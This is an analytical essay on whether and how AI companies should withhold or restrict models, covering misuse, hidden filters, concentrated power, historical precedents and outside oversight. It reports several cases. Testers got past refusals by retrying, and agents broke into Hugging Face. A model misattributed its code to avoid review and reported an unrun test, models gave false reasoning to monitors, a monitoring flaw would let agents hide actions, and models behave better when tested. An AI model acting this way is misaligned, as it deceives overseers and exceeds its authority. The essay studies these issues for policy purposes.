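But unskilled attackers already have some help. AISI found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help write attacks. Attackers don't need expensive chips either, because companies sell access to these models over the internet. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Withholding a stronger model therefore protects people only from what it can do beyond these models.

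Instead of withholding a model, a company can also take the milder step of releasing it with filters that block dangerous requests, which can keep unskilled attackers from misusing it. If the weights are open, experts can remove the filters, but the filters may still deter people who don't know how to remove them.

Filters can delay defenders too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions from the break-in with commercial AI models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records away from outside companies.

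Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen, and that the case doesn't show that open release would have prevented the attack. Hugging Face recommended that defenders have a tested model of their own ready for work that hosted models refuse. It did not ask companies to drop their safeguards. The recommendation is sensible, but for now it makes emergency defence depend on open models that are months behind the best closed ones.

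### Four release policies

Commey compares four policies: keeping the model under controlled access, giving selected defenders a head start before public release, releasing open weights with safeguards at once, and releasing them with minimal restrictions. He scores each policy by adding up the benefits of access, then subtracting the harm from both kinds of attacker and the lasting harm of a release that nobody can undo. With his illustrative inputs, the head start scores slightly higher than safeguarded open weights, and controlled access is third. The best-scoring head start lasts 1.72 years, but he warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year limit he imposed.

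Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on which values he thought worth trying, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the input ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights. Someone who chose the ranges to suit a conclusion could make either policy look much better.

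The harm from unskilled attackers affected the results more than how quickly skilled attackers found substitutes, and this pattern is more informative than the totals. Controlled access won 38.2% of the cases in which unskilled attackers did the most harm, and 2.5% of those in which they did the least. It won 25.3% of the cases in which skilled attackers found substitutes most slowly, and 12.9% of those in which they found them fastest. These figures also depend on the chosen ranges, but they agree with the simpler argument about substitutes. A company that wants to justify keeping a model closed should therefore show how many new attackers a release would create, and why filters would not stop them.

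## What does the party that withholds an AI model gain or give up?

Withholding a model affects the company that owns it, as well as attackers and defenders. The company usually keeps using the model while others wait, and may use it to help build the next one. It also gives up money it could have earned by selling to everyone. These facts don't settle whether the restriction protects the public, but they affect how much control it gives the company and how far outsiders should trust the company's account of it.

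### The advantage of holding the full model

In 2023 some researchers and lawmakers wanted governments to license the development of advanced AI models. Jeremy Howard, who runs the non-profit research group fast.ai, objected in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that this would concentrate power. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can guarantee will never cause harm. He argued that the only sure way to prevent misuse is to keep people away from the model itself and give them a limited service, such as a chat window.

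People inside a company that withholds a model still have full access to it. They can retrain it for new tasks, study and change its parameters, and use it to develop a better one, so their lead may grow. Outsiders who want to compete must either train their own model, which Howard estimated would cost about $100 million at the time, or steal one. He feared that the most powerful technology would end up in the hands of groups with enormous resources or few scruples.

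Howard also argued that controls would fail because models are only numbers and easy to copy. But if copies spread to everyone, they would end the lasting monopoly he feared. Both claims can be true only if the thieves keep what they steal to themselves, as an intelligence agency probably would. The public has also not had to wait long so far. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, which suggests a lead long enough to profit from but too short to dominate a society, unless being ahead helps a developer get further ahead.

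There was little sign of such a feedback loop by June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that AI was speeding up the company's work, mainly the engineering, but was well short of doubling its pace of progress. On Anthropic's combined index of test results, Mythos 5 was about as far above the older trend as Mythos Preview had been, whereas a self-reinforcing lead should have widened the gap. METR, an outside testing group, found its own results consistent with roughly normal progress, though it wanted more time and information. This is fair evidence, but Anthropic measures its own speed and keeps some figures private for competitive reasons.

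In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how exclusive access could turn into political power. People who seize power normally need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Sufficiently capable AI systems could replace many of those soldiers and officials. If only a few leaders had the best systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons, they might then act before anyone else could notice or resist.

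Nobody has done this, and it would take much more capable systems than the ones Anthropic described in June. Still, the argument covers the institutions that would have to stop the holder, which advocates of withholding tend to forget. Davidson and his colleagues recommend sharing such capabilities among several independent parties, which is much more limited than giving them to everyone.

### Many holders or few

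The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the main argument for restriction in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball stands for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, physicists might have discovered that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would then have destroyed cities, even if nearly everyone else had been peaceful. Bostrom thought such a society would need extremely effective policing and international control, and acknowledged that a tyrant could abuse both.

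The number of people who have a technology affects the chance that someone misuses it. Suppose each holder has a one-in-a-million chance of using it for a massacre, independently of the others. With a million holders, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With twenty holders, it is about 0.002%.

But the calculation assumes the twenty were picked at random. People who control a powerful technology have unusual opportunities, and some of them sought that position. The calculation also includes only attempts to do harm, not whether other holders can stop them.

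The disagreement between Bostrom and Howard depends largely on whether other people with the same model can defend against its misuse. If the dangerous ability is making a contagious virus, a neighbour's copy of the model does little to stop the outbreak. If it is finding software flaws or planning a political campaign, other people with the same ability can repair the flaws or campaign against the plan. Bostrom's argument is therefore stronger for biology, and Howard's argument about concentrated power is stronger for hacking, persuasion and military planning. A company could reasonably share those abilities more widely than biological ones, although models tend to acquire both together.

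Publishing a model's weights also spreads power less evenly than it may seem. *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed* (2024), by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, argues that people who build on a free model still depend on large firms for chips, data centres and programming tools. The firms can also profit from outsiders' unpaid improvements. This is a good reason to doubt that open weights would end the dominance of big companies. But the maker of an open model cannot switch off other people's copies, which removes an important kind of control. For the foreign users who lost Fable 5 overnight in June 2026, that would have mattered more than who made their chips.

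### The limit that Fable 5's users could not see

Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to go public, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The launch announcement said Fable would pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and distillation (training one model on another's answers) to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user.

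The 319-page system card described a fourth limit that was not in the announcement. It covered frontier development of language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. When Fable detected such a request, it would give a deliberately weaker answer, and the user would not know.

Only this fourth limit was hidden. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the card's original text, in which Anthropic explained that it would keep Fable in use but weaken it by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described the hidden limit as a quiet switch to a lesser model, but that was closer to how the three visible limits worked.

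The protests began within hours, and Anthropic apologised the next day. It kept the limit but made it visible, so Opus 4.8 now answers these requests and the user sees a notice. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's reasons for originally hiding the limit. The company said that a visible filter takes longer to build well because people can probe it until they get past it, and that a hidden one could be narrower, make fewer mistakes and be ready sooner.

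This argument has some merit. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have published a method for getting past Anthropic's filters by trying many prompts and observing which ones the filters flag, and a hidden filter gives no such signal. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic did not also hide its filters for hacking and biology, where a successful attacker could do more harm. The World Trade Organization's judges made the same kind of comparison between salmon and herring. Anthropic might answer that it had longer to prepare the other filters, but that would not explain why the launch announcement did not mention the fourth limit.

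Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures are reassuring for most customers but are a poor measure of the effect on competition, because very few organisations build frontier models.

The secrecy also harmed people Anthropic had no reason to hinder. Much research on making AI safe involves training models, and a filter can misclassify some of it as frontier development. A safety researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether Fable had failed or Anthropic had weakened it. Because the limit was hidden, users could not report the filter's mistakes or notice if Anthropic later widened the limit. Anthropic warned that the visible version would catch more innocent requests at first, but users can report those.

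### Which part served safety, and which part hindered rivals?

The limit on distillation protected both safety and the developer's commercial interests, unlike the limits on hacking and biology. Someone who copies a model may get its dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and also gets a competing product cheaply. The limit on frontier development is the hardest to justify on safety grounds.

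Anthropic said it worried that Fable would help other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Elsewhere in the card, it added that a misbehaving model might undermine research at another AI company, and that Anthropic can monitor its own staff's use much better than a competitor's. The difference in monitoring is real, but Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to undermine such research.

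If the danger comes from careless developers, a developer with good safeguards should be able to qualify for full access. Anthropic described no way to qualify, and the limit shut out careful competitors along with reckless ones. Anthropic can write requirements for applicants, as it did in its October programme for hacking tools. Its own researchers also used Mythos 5 extensively while the limit was in place. Whatever Anthropic's motives were, the limit did badly on the tests of equal rules and milder measures.

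There are also signs of a commercial purpose. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers from building competing models, and it presented the new filter partly as a way to enforce that ban. One heading in the card calls the filters "competitive use safeguards". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that the company was worried mainly about rivals in China. That would make the filter more reasonable, since a written ban does not stop people who ignore the terms of service, but it does not explain why the filter also covers rivals who follow them.

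Safety and advantage are hard to separate here because both depend on how much Fable would have sped up a rival. The more it would have helped, the more harm the limit prevents and the more advantage it gives Anthropic. Proof that the model is good at AI research therefore cannot show which purpose the limit serves. Evidence about rivals' safeguards would be more useful, but Anthropic gave none in the card to support excluding every rival.

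The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the limit and thought Anthropic had fully legitimate reasons for not wanting others to develop frontier models with Fable. He added that the alternative to a filtered Fable was the older Opus, not unfiltered Mythos. This is a fair reply to customers who complained that the filters made Fable disappointing. It does little to justify the secrecy, because people who knew they were getting Opus could have judged its answers accordingly.

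Willison quotes Howard as arguing that a company that has the best model and thinks AI development should slow down should make sure it cannot use the model itself. The argument applies to Anthropic, which had called a week earlier for an international mechanism to slow or pause development. A complete ban on internal use would go too far, since the company's staff need to test a model to make it safer. But Anthropic could have promised not to use Mythos 5 to build its successor until others could use the model too. Giving up that advantage would have made its safety rationale much easier to believe.

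### When the model itself is unreliable

Vetting customers can reduce misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm. But an honest hospital can suffer as much as anyone from misbehaviour, in which the model does something harmful that its user did not ask for.

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Inc. Russia reports that in November OpenAI described this as a delay while developers brought the model up to the company's safety standards. Withholding the model from paying customers as well as the public suited this danger better than releasing it to an approved list, because vetting customers does not make a model more likely to stay within its authorised scope.

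A company that keeps a model to itself still faces risks from using it. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 gives examples from its own staff's use. In one, the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. In another, it reported a security problem based on a test it had never run. Anthropic found no sign of long-term deception, so these were closer to bad shortcuts than to a sustained plan to deceive, but they happened even though the people using the model were authorised and meant no harm.

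Internal models can also harm outsiders. In July, agents in an OpenAI experiment that was closed to customers broke into Hugging Face.

On 24 November, Axios reported on a wider dispute at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen people familiar with it. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the most advanced internal models reportedly gave false explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models internal and whether to keep training new ones at all. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that some thought the problems could still be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

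Anonymous reports of this kind deserve some caution, because nobody outside the companies can examine the models. A frightening story about a secret model can also be good advertising for its maker. But many employees of AI companies own shares and would lose money if training stopped, which makes their warnings more credible than a rival's.

Anthropic told Axios that it might hold models back even if that hurt its own interests, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That is right, so internal use needs its own justification. The company should be able to explain what the model is for, what it can access, who monitors it and how they can stop it. OpenAI has introduced a system called Control Room, which lets staff monitor the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stop dangerous ones. This addresses part of the problem, but OpenAI still decides what counts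 as dangerous.

The table compares what choosing customers and keeping a model in-house can do about different dangers.

| Danger | Choosing customers | Keeping the model in-house |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to cause harm | Helps if the vetting works | Helps, except against thieves and insiders |
| The model exceeds its instructions | Helps only if the customers supervise it well | Protects customers, but the model may still reach outside systems |
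| Careless rivals build on it | Helps, but may exclude careful rivals too | Helps, but the holder's own lead may grow |
| A few people use it to gain power | Helps if the customers are independent of the holder | Makes it worse |

Internal-only use raises the most concern about concentrated power because the company keeps both the model and the knowledge of what it can do. The benefits can be considerable. Daily Sabah, citing Axios, reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Mathematicians everywhere can check and use published proofs, but the public gets no comparable benefit when the company uses the same model to improve its software or its next model.

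Business Today reports that one compromise under consideration is to offer advanced systems only through specific business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would let outsiders share more of the benefits and prevent some misuse. It would protect less against a model that hides its reasoning, which could also mislead people about a narrow task.

### What withholding costs the company

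A company that refuses to sell a model loses revenue, and it may lose customers permanently if competitors keep releasing better models. In June, Mint described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing closely for business customers and investors, with both preparing to sell shares to the public. A long delay would be an expensive form of publicity for such a company, so it is some evidence that the company takes the danger seriously.

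The strength of that evidence depends on what the company keeps. It may only be postponing revenue, and it can still use the model for its own work in the meantime. Halting training is a more convincing sacrifice because it also slows the company's own progress. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training some systems, and Business Today reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. It is hard to explain these decisions as attempts by the companies to keep a good model for themselves.

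A shortage of chips can also explain some limited releases. A large model needs many chips to run, and a company without enough of them has to ration access whatever it thinks about safety. Such a company would give up nothing by announcing that the model is too dangerous for wide release, and this would sound better than admitting to the shortage.

A chip shortage explains some restrictions better than others. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same parameters, so by June Anthropic could run a model of this size for the general public. A shortage cannot explain why the filters blocked questions about hacking but not about poetry. It might better explain why only about fifty organisations had Mythos Preview in April. Safety and a chip shortage could both have been reasons, since a company gives up less by being cautious when it could not have served everyone anyway. It would help to know whether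 access widened when new safeguards were ready or when new chips arrived, but both may well have come in the same months.

The hidden limit on Fable 5 also lost Anthropic the trust of people who usually agree with it about safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the limit "raises the status of the argument that AI safety has been hype" to excuse monopoly. Sayash Kapoor, whose work on marginal risk the previous section described, told the Wall Street Journal that the reaction had been "uniform disdain". If Anthropic later withholds a model that is dangerous, more people will suspect a commercial trick, and they may resist a restriction that protects them.

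### Do AI companies want strict rules or weak ones?

A company's advantage lasts longer if the government protects it, as Stigler argued about established industries. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied whether something similar was happening in AI. They counted industry influence as regulatory capture only when the resulting policy went against the public interest, so a company persuading a legislature to pass a good law does not count.

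In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 anonymous interviews with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They gave each person a list of ways an industry can influence policy, asked which mattered most in AI, and then asked for examples.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
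|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about its influence. They worried mainly about weak or absent rules, and less about strict rules that keep out newcomers. Wei and colleagues also point to the European Union, where AI companies fought regulation of general-purpose models. In the United States, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and the industry had hired 85% of them.

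These results help correct the idea that AI companies talk about danger to get strict rules that only they can afford. However, the counts show which channels experts thought of after the researchers showed them a list, not how well each channel worked. Experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would often disagree about whether a policy was against the public interest. And the interviews took place more than two years before the American government began to help decide who could use a new model.

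A company can also lobby against one rule while wanting another. One person in the study described efforts to shift duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them. Such a rule is weak for a large developer and burdensome for its smaller customers. A company's opposition to regulation therefore doesn't prove that it isn't seeking an advantage.

The same caution applies to the critics. Wei and his colleagues note that some accusations of capture come from companies that would benefit if others believed them. For example, a firm that gives away its models gains if people see every restriction on open weights as a plot by its competitors. As with Yandle's bootleggers, having something to gain doesn't make the accusation false.

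Withholding a model probably helps its maker set the agenda and manage information, two of the channels the experts named most often. If officials can't use a model, they depend on its maker to tell them what it can do, and the maker then helps define the danger and the acceptable remedies. Government institutes that run their own tests are less dependent, but only for models that companies let them access.

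## How does a restriction end, and who can challenge it?

If officials depend on a company to tell them how dangerous its model is, they will also depend on it to tell them when the danger has passed. A restriction can then outlast its reason without anyone outside the company noticing. The United States once limited satellite navigation, patents and a magazine article on grounds of national security. The outcomes varied widely, depending largely on who had to decide whether to keep each limit.

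### A blurred signal with a date for review

From 1990 the US Defense Department added errors to the civilian GPS signal so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. Military receivers could remove the errors, but civilians could count on an accuracy of only about 100 metres.

Engineers soon found a way round the errors that the US government had added to civilian GPS signals. A receiver at a precisely surveyed spot can compare its true position with the one GPS gives and broadcast the difference to nearby receivers, which then correct their own positions to within a few metres. The US Coast Guard built such a service for ships, so the government was paying to remove its own errors. A capable enemy could have built one too. The errors also hindered American soldiers in the Gulf War. The army had too few military receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones, so the Pentagon switched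 the errors off until the war was over.

In 1995 a committee of the National Research Council recommended that the government immediately stop degrading the civilian GPS signal. In a more cautious directive of March 1996, President Clinton announced that the government intended to stop within ten years. From 2000, the president would decide every year whether to continue, after an assessment by the defense secretary and other departments. Clinton ended the practice in the first year of these reviews, on the night of 1 May 2000. Officials then promised civilian users accuracy of about 20 metres, and many users did better. At one monitored site, the radius of the circle containing 95% of measured positions shrank from 45 metres to 6.3 metres.

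By then the military had shown that it could block GPS in a chosen region, a milder measure than making it less accurate for the whole world. Millions of people and a growing industry also wanted the better signal, so the review date wasn't the only reason the restriction ended. But the date gave the armed forces several years to prepare and meant someone had to make a decision.

### Secrecy orders that officials keep renewing

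Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts at most a year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times.

At the end of September 2022, 6,057 of these orders were in force, up from fewer than 5,000 in the early 2000s. Many cover inventions that the government paid for, so the total overstates the number of private inventors silenced. Some weapon designs may deserve decades of secrecy, but officials seem to lift only about one order in a hundred each year. At that rate, half of today's orders would still be in force after nearly seventy years.

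An inventor can ask the patent office to lift or relax an order, and can appeal to the commerce secretary. But the secretary will usually know less about the danger than the agency that originally judged it. The inventor can also claim compensation from the agency and sue if it refuses or offers too little. The inventor must prove actual loss, which is hard for an invention that nobody has been allowed to sell. An inventor who ignores the order can lose the patent rights and go to prison for up to two years.

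Publicity has sometimes worked better. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering a cipher device. His university protested publicly and officials lifted the order within about two months, but most inventors have no university to protest for them.

GPS and secret patents both had a yearly review, so a review date is clearly not enough. The president made a single decision about GPS, with advice from several departments, while its users watched. For patents, an agency reviews thousands of its own requests for secrecy, and hardly anyone else knows enough to object. Patent law also suspends the one-year limit on secrecy orders during a declared national emergency. The one President Truman declared during the Korean War formally lasted until 1978.

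### The magazine that could not read the case against it

In early 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government sued under the atomic energy law, which treats such information as secret no matter who works it out.

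Much of the government's evidence was secret too. The magazine's lawyers could read the secret filings once they had security clearances, but couldn't discuss them with Morland or his editors, who understood the article best. Judge Robert Warren had to assess the article's marginal risk, meaning whether it would give a foreign government information that wasn't easily available elsewhere. In March he barred publication. He reasoned that wrongly barring the article would infringe the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

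In May a researcher working for the defence found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government replied that someone had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren kept the ban. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, that described much of the same design. The government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in November.

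The ban ended because the information got out before the appeals court had ruled. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, although such help would be hard to detect. Warren may have been right to take the risk seriously, but he needed someone with a clearance and no stake in the case to search the public record for him. He had proposed a panel of mediators, which the government accepted but the magazine declined.

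### What an outside check on an AI company needs

An outsider who wants to know whether a company should still withhold a model needs access to the evidence of danger. Testing the finished model is becoming less informative, because some models can tell a test from ordinary use and behave more safely during the test. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access. Apollo's business is testing AI models, so it would benefit from a rule granting that access, but the argument is sound because training records and logs of a model's work inside the company may show behaviour that the model doesn't display in a test.

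Evaluators also need to be independent of the company. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of auditors' independence in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories polluted less. Repeating a pollution reading is much easier than checking a claim about a model's hidden reasoning, so someone auditing an AI company who wanted to please the client would probably be harder to catch.

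The evaluators must then be free to publish, since otherwise the company can keep the report private and quote only the reassuring parts. Finally, someone outside the company, though not necessarily the evaluators, must be able to change the decision in response to the findings. Otherwise the evaluators can only advise.

### OpenAI lets evaluators in

An early trial at OpenAI shows that even limited outside access can uncover weaknesses in a company's safeguards. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected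 its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed.

On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe the agreements in detail.

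| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI approves which employees it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
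| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training, by studying the inside of a model | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The four evaluators can see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. But an employee with something embarrassing to report may not want the company to know about the conversation. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly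 for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders, and thezvi thinks this could discourage others from talking.

Apollo negotiated better publication terms than METR and Redwood had in the summer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how removals affect its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. However, OpenAI can still withhold evidence from Apollo in the first place. It may do so because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. These reasons are legitimate, but an outsider will often be unable to tell whether they apply.

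Less than three weeks later, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about what they had agreed to. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI took the assignment to cover "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and complained that Apollo was trying to influence a decision while talks continued, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). The Arabic news site Elbadil (2026) reports a more specific reply from a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said that the "part" was the complete training run of a new frontier model.

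If that reply is accurate, Apollo was getting more than Meinke's phrase suggests, but still not enough for the whole assignment. Apollo had announced that it would also examine whether models attempt subversion while OpenAI's staff use them, which it could not learn from any training run. Chen's word "initial" leaves open that the rest will come later, and the pilot lasts four months, so it is too early to conclude that OpenAI has broken the agreement. The evidence is stronger that Altman has not yet kept his promise, because Transluce said that its own access did not meet the "employee-like" standard either, and NPR had reported the same complaint from researchers in November, before this quarrel began.

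The four assessments also don't cover whether OpenAI chooses its customers fairly or whether a restricted model still needs restricting. They concern how models behave during training and inside the company. A security firm that OpenAI refuses could not appeal to any of these evaluators.

### Auditors by the end of December

OpenAI presented the assessments partly as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. CNA reports that the government and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will keep the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and will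 "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

Deadlines are better than a general promise because anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But the auditor is not fully independent, because the company hires it, as the factories in Gujarat hired theirs. Company directors are not fully independent either, since they have a duty to protect the business. The milestones CNA lists don't include a public report or any power to stop or require a release.

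The accord could grow into a system like the one for overseeing financial auditors, but that would require a law. American companies still pay the firms that audit their accounts, but after Enron's accounting scandal, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect those firms and discipline those that break the rules.

Courts already have some of the powers that the evaluators and auditors lack. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In a lawsuit, the state can demand documents, and a judge can order a company to change its conduct. But a lawsuit usually starts after something has gone wrong.

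### Giving the decision to a regulator

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators, such as national AI safety institutes, should decide who can use which systems. Anyone could use or download the bounded systems in the lowest tier, which are meant for education. Researchers and businesses would register to use the stronger models in the middle tier, and only vetted organisations could use the most powerful ones.

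A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes of the field where people use it (D), and its purpose and safety record (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A model rated 1, 1, 3 and 1 would therefore go into the top tier. This is cautious, because a good rating in one respect cannot offset a danger in another. But one mistaken rating is enough to restrict a model, and a good safety record cannot move a model out of the top tier if its capability puts it there.

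Neither this formula nor the proposal's limit on access accounts for substitutes. Suppose a regulator puts a model in the top tier for its hacking ability, and a year later anyone can download an equivalent. The restricted model now adds almost no risk, but its ratings are the same, so it stays restricted unless the regulator changes the thresholds. The proposal sets no expiry date for restrictions and provides no way to appeal them. It acknowledges that restricting the most powerful models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that giving vetted researchers access would only partly reduce this problem.

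thezvi's *AI #197* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out five things that AI legislation should include. OpenAI's leaders answered within hours with a plan for limits on how capable AI may become, which would loosen as safety techniques improve. They did not say who would enforce these limits, according to a Turkish report, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Faisal reports that OpenAI thinks the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models. That may be true of most agencies, but the British and American testing institutes have already found weaknesses in such models, and a government can hire more such testers.

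A more serious objection is that a regulator can abuse its control too. The US government cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models in June 2026 without publishing its evidence. Regulators can also side with an established company, as the FCC did when it backed AT&T against the maker of the Hush-A-Phone. And if a regulator refuses an applicant, the applicant can't turn to a competing regulator.

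The main reason to prefer a regulator over a private company is that the law can bind a regulator in ways that rarely apply to a company. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected by the Constitution, that any ban before a court rules must be brief, and that the court must rule promptly. The appeals judges who ruled for Daniel Bernstein in 1999 applied the same standard to encryption licences. Access to an AI model may not have the constitutional protection that films have, but a legislature could write the same safeguards into an AI law. Without them, a regulator might be as free as a company to abuse the power to restrict access.

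### What a good expiry rule would contain

Suppose a regulator limits a new hacking model to approved defenders on 1 January. It could attach a rule like this:

> The limit ends on 1 July, or within 30 days of the public release of a model that does about as well on the agreed tests. The review panel may renew the limit for up to six months if the developer or the government shows that wider access would cause substantial harm that milder measures would not prevent. If the panel has not decided by 1 July, every applicant who meets the published security requirements receives access.

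The restriction ends when an equivalent model is released, so outsiders must be able to measure equivalence. OpenAI has suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and Webtekno points out that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code. A fixed set of hacking tests run by a public institute would be better, provided the institute keeps some of them secret.

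A trigger may never occur, so the rule also needs an end date. Six months is reasonable for hacking, where the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026. A longer period might be better for biology, because the danger may not shrink much in six months.

The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to keep the restriction, mainly because they hold the evidence. If applicants had to prove that a model was safe, the developer could keep the restriction by refusing to let them test it. How much proof the developer needs should depend on the stakes, and for a possible pandemic a reasonable suspicion might be enough.

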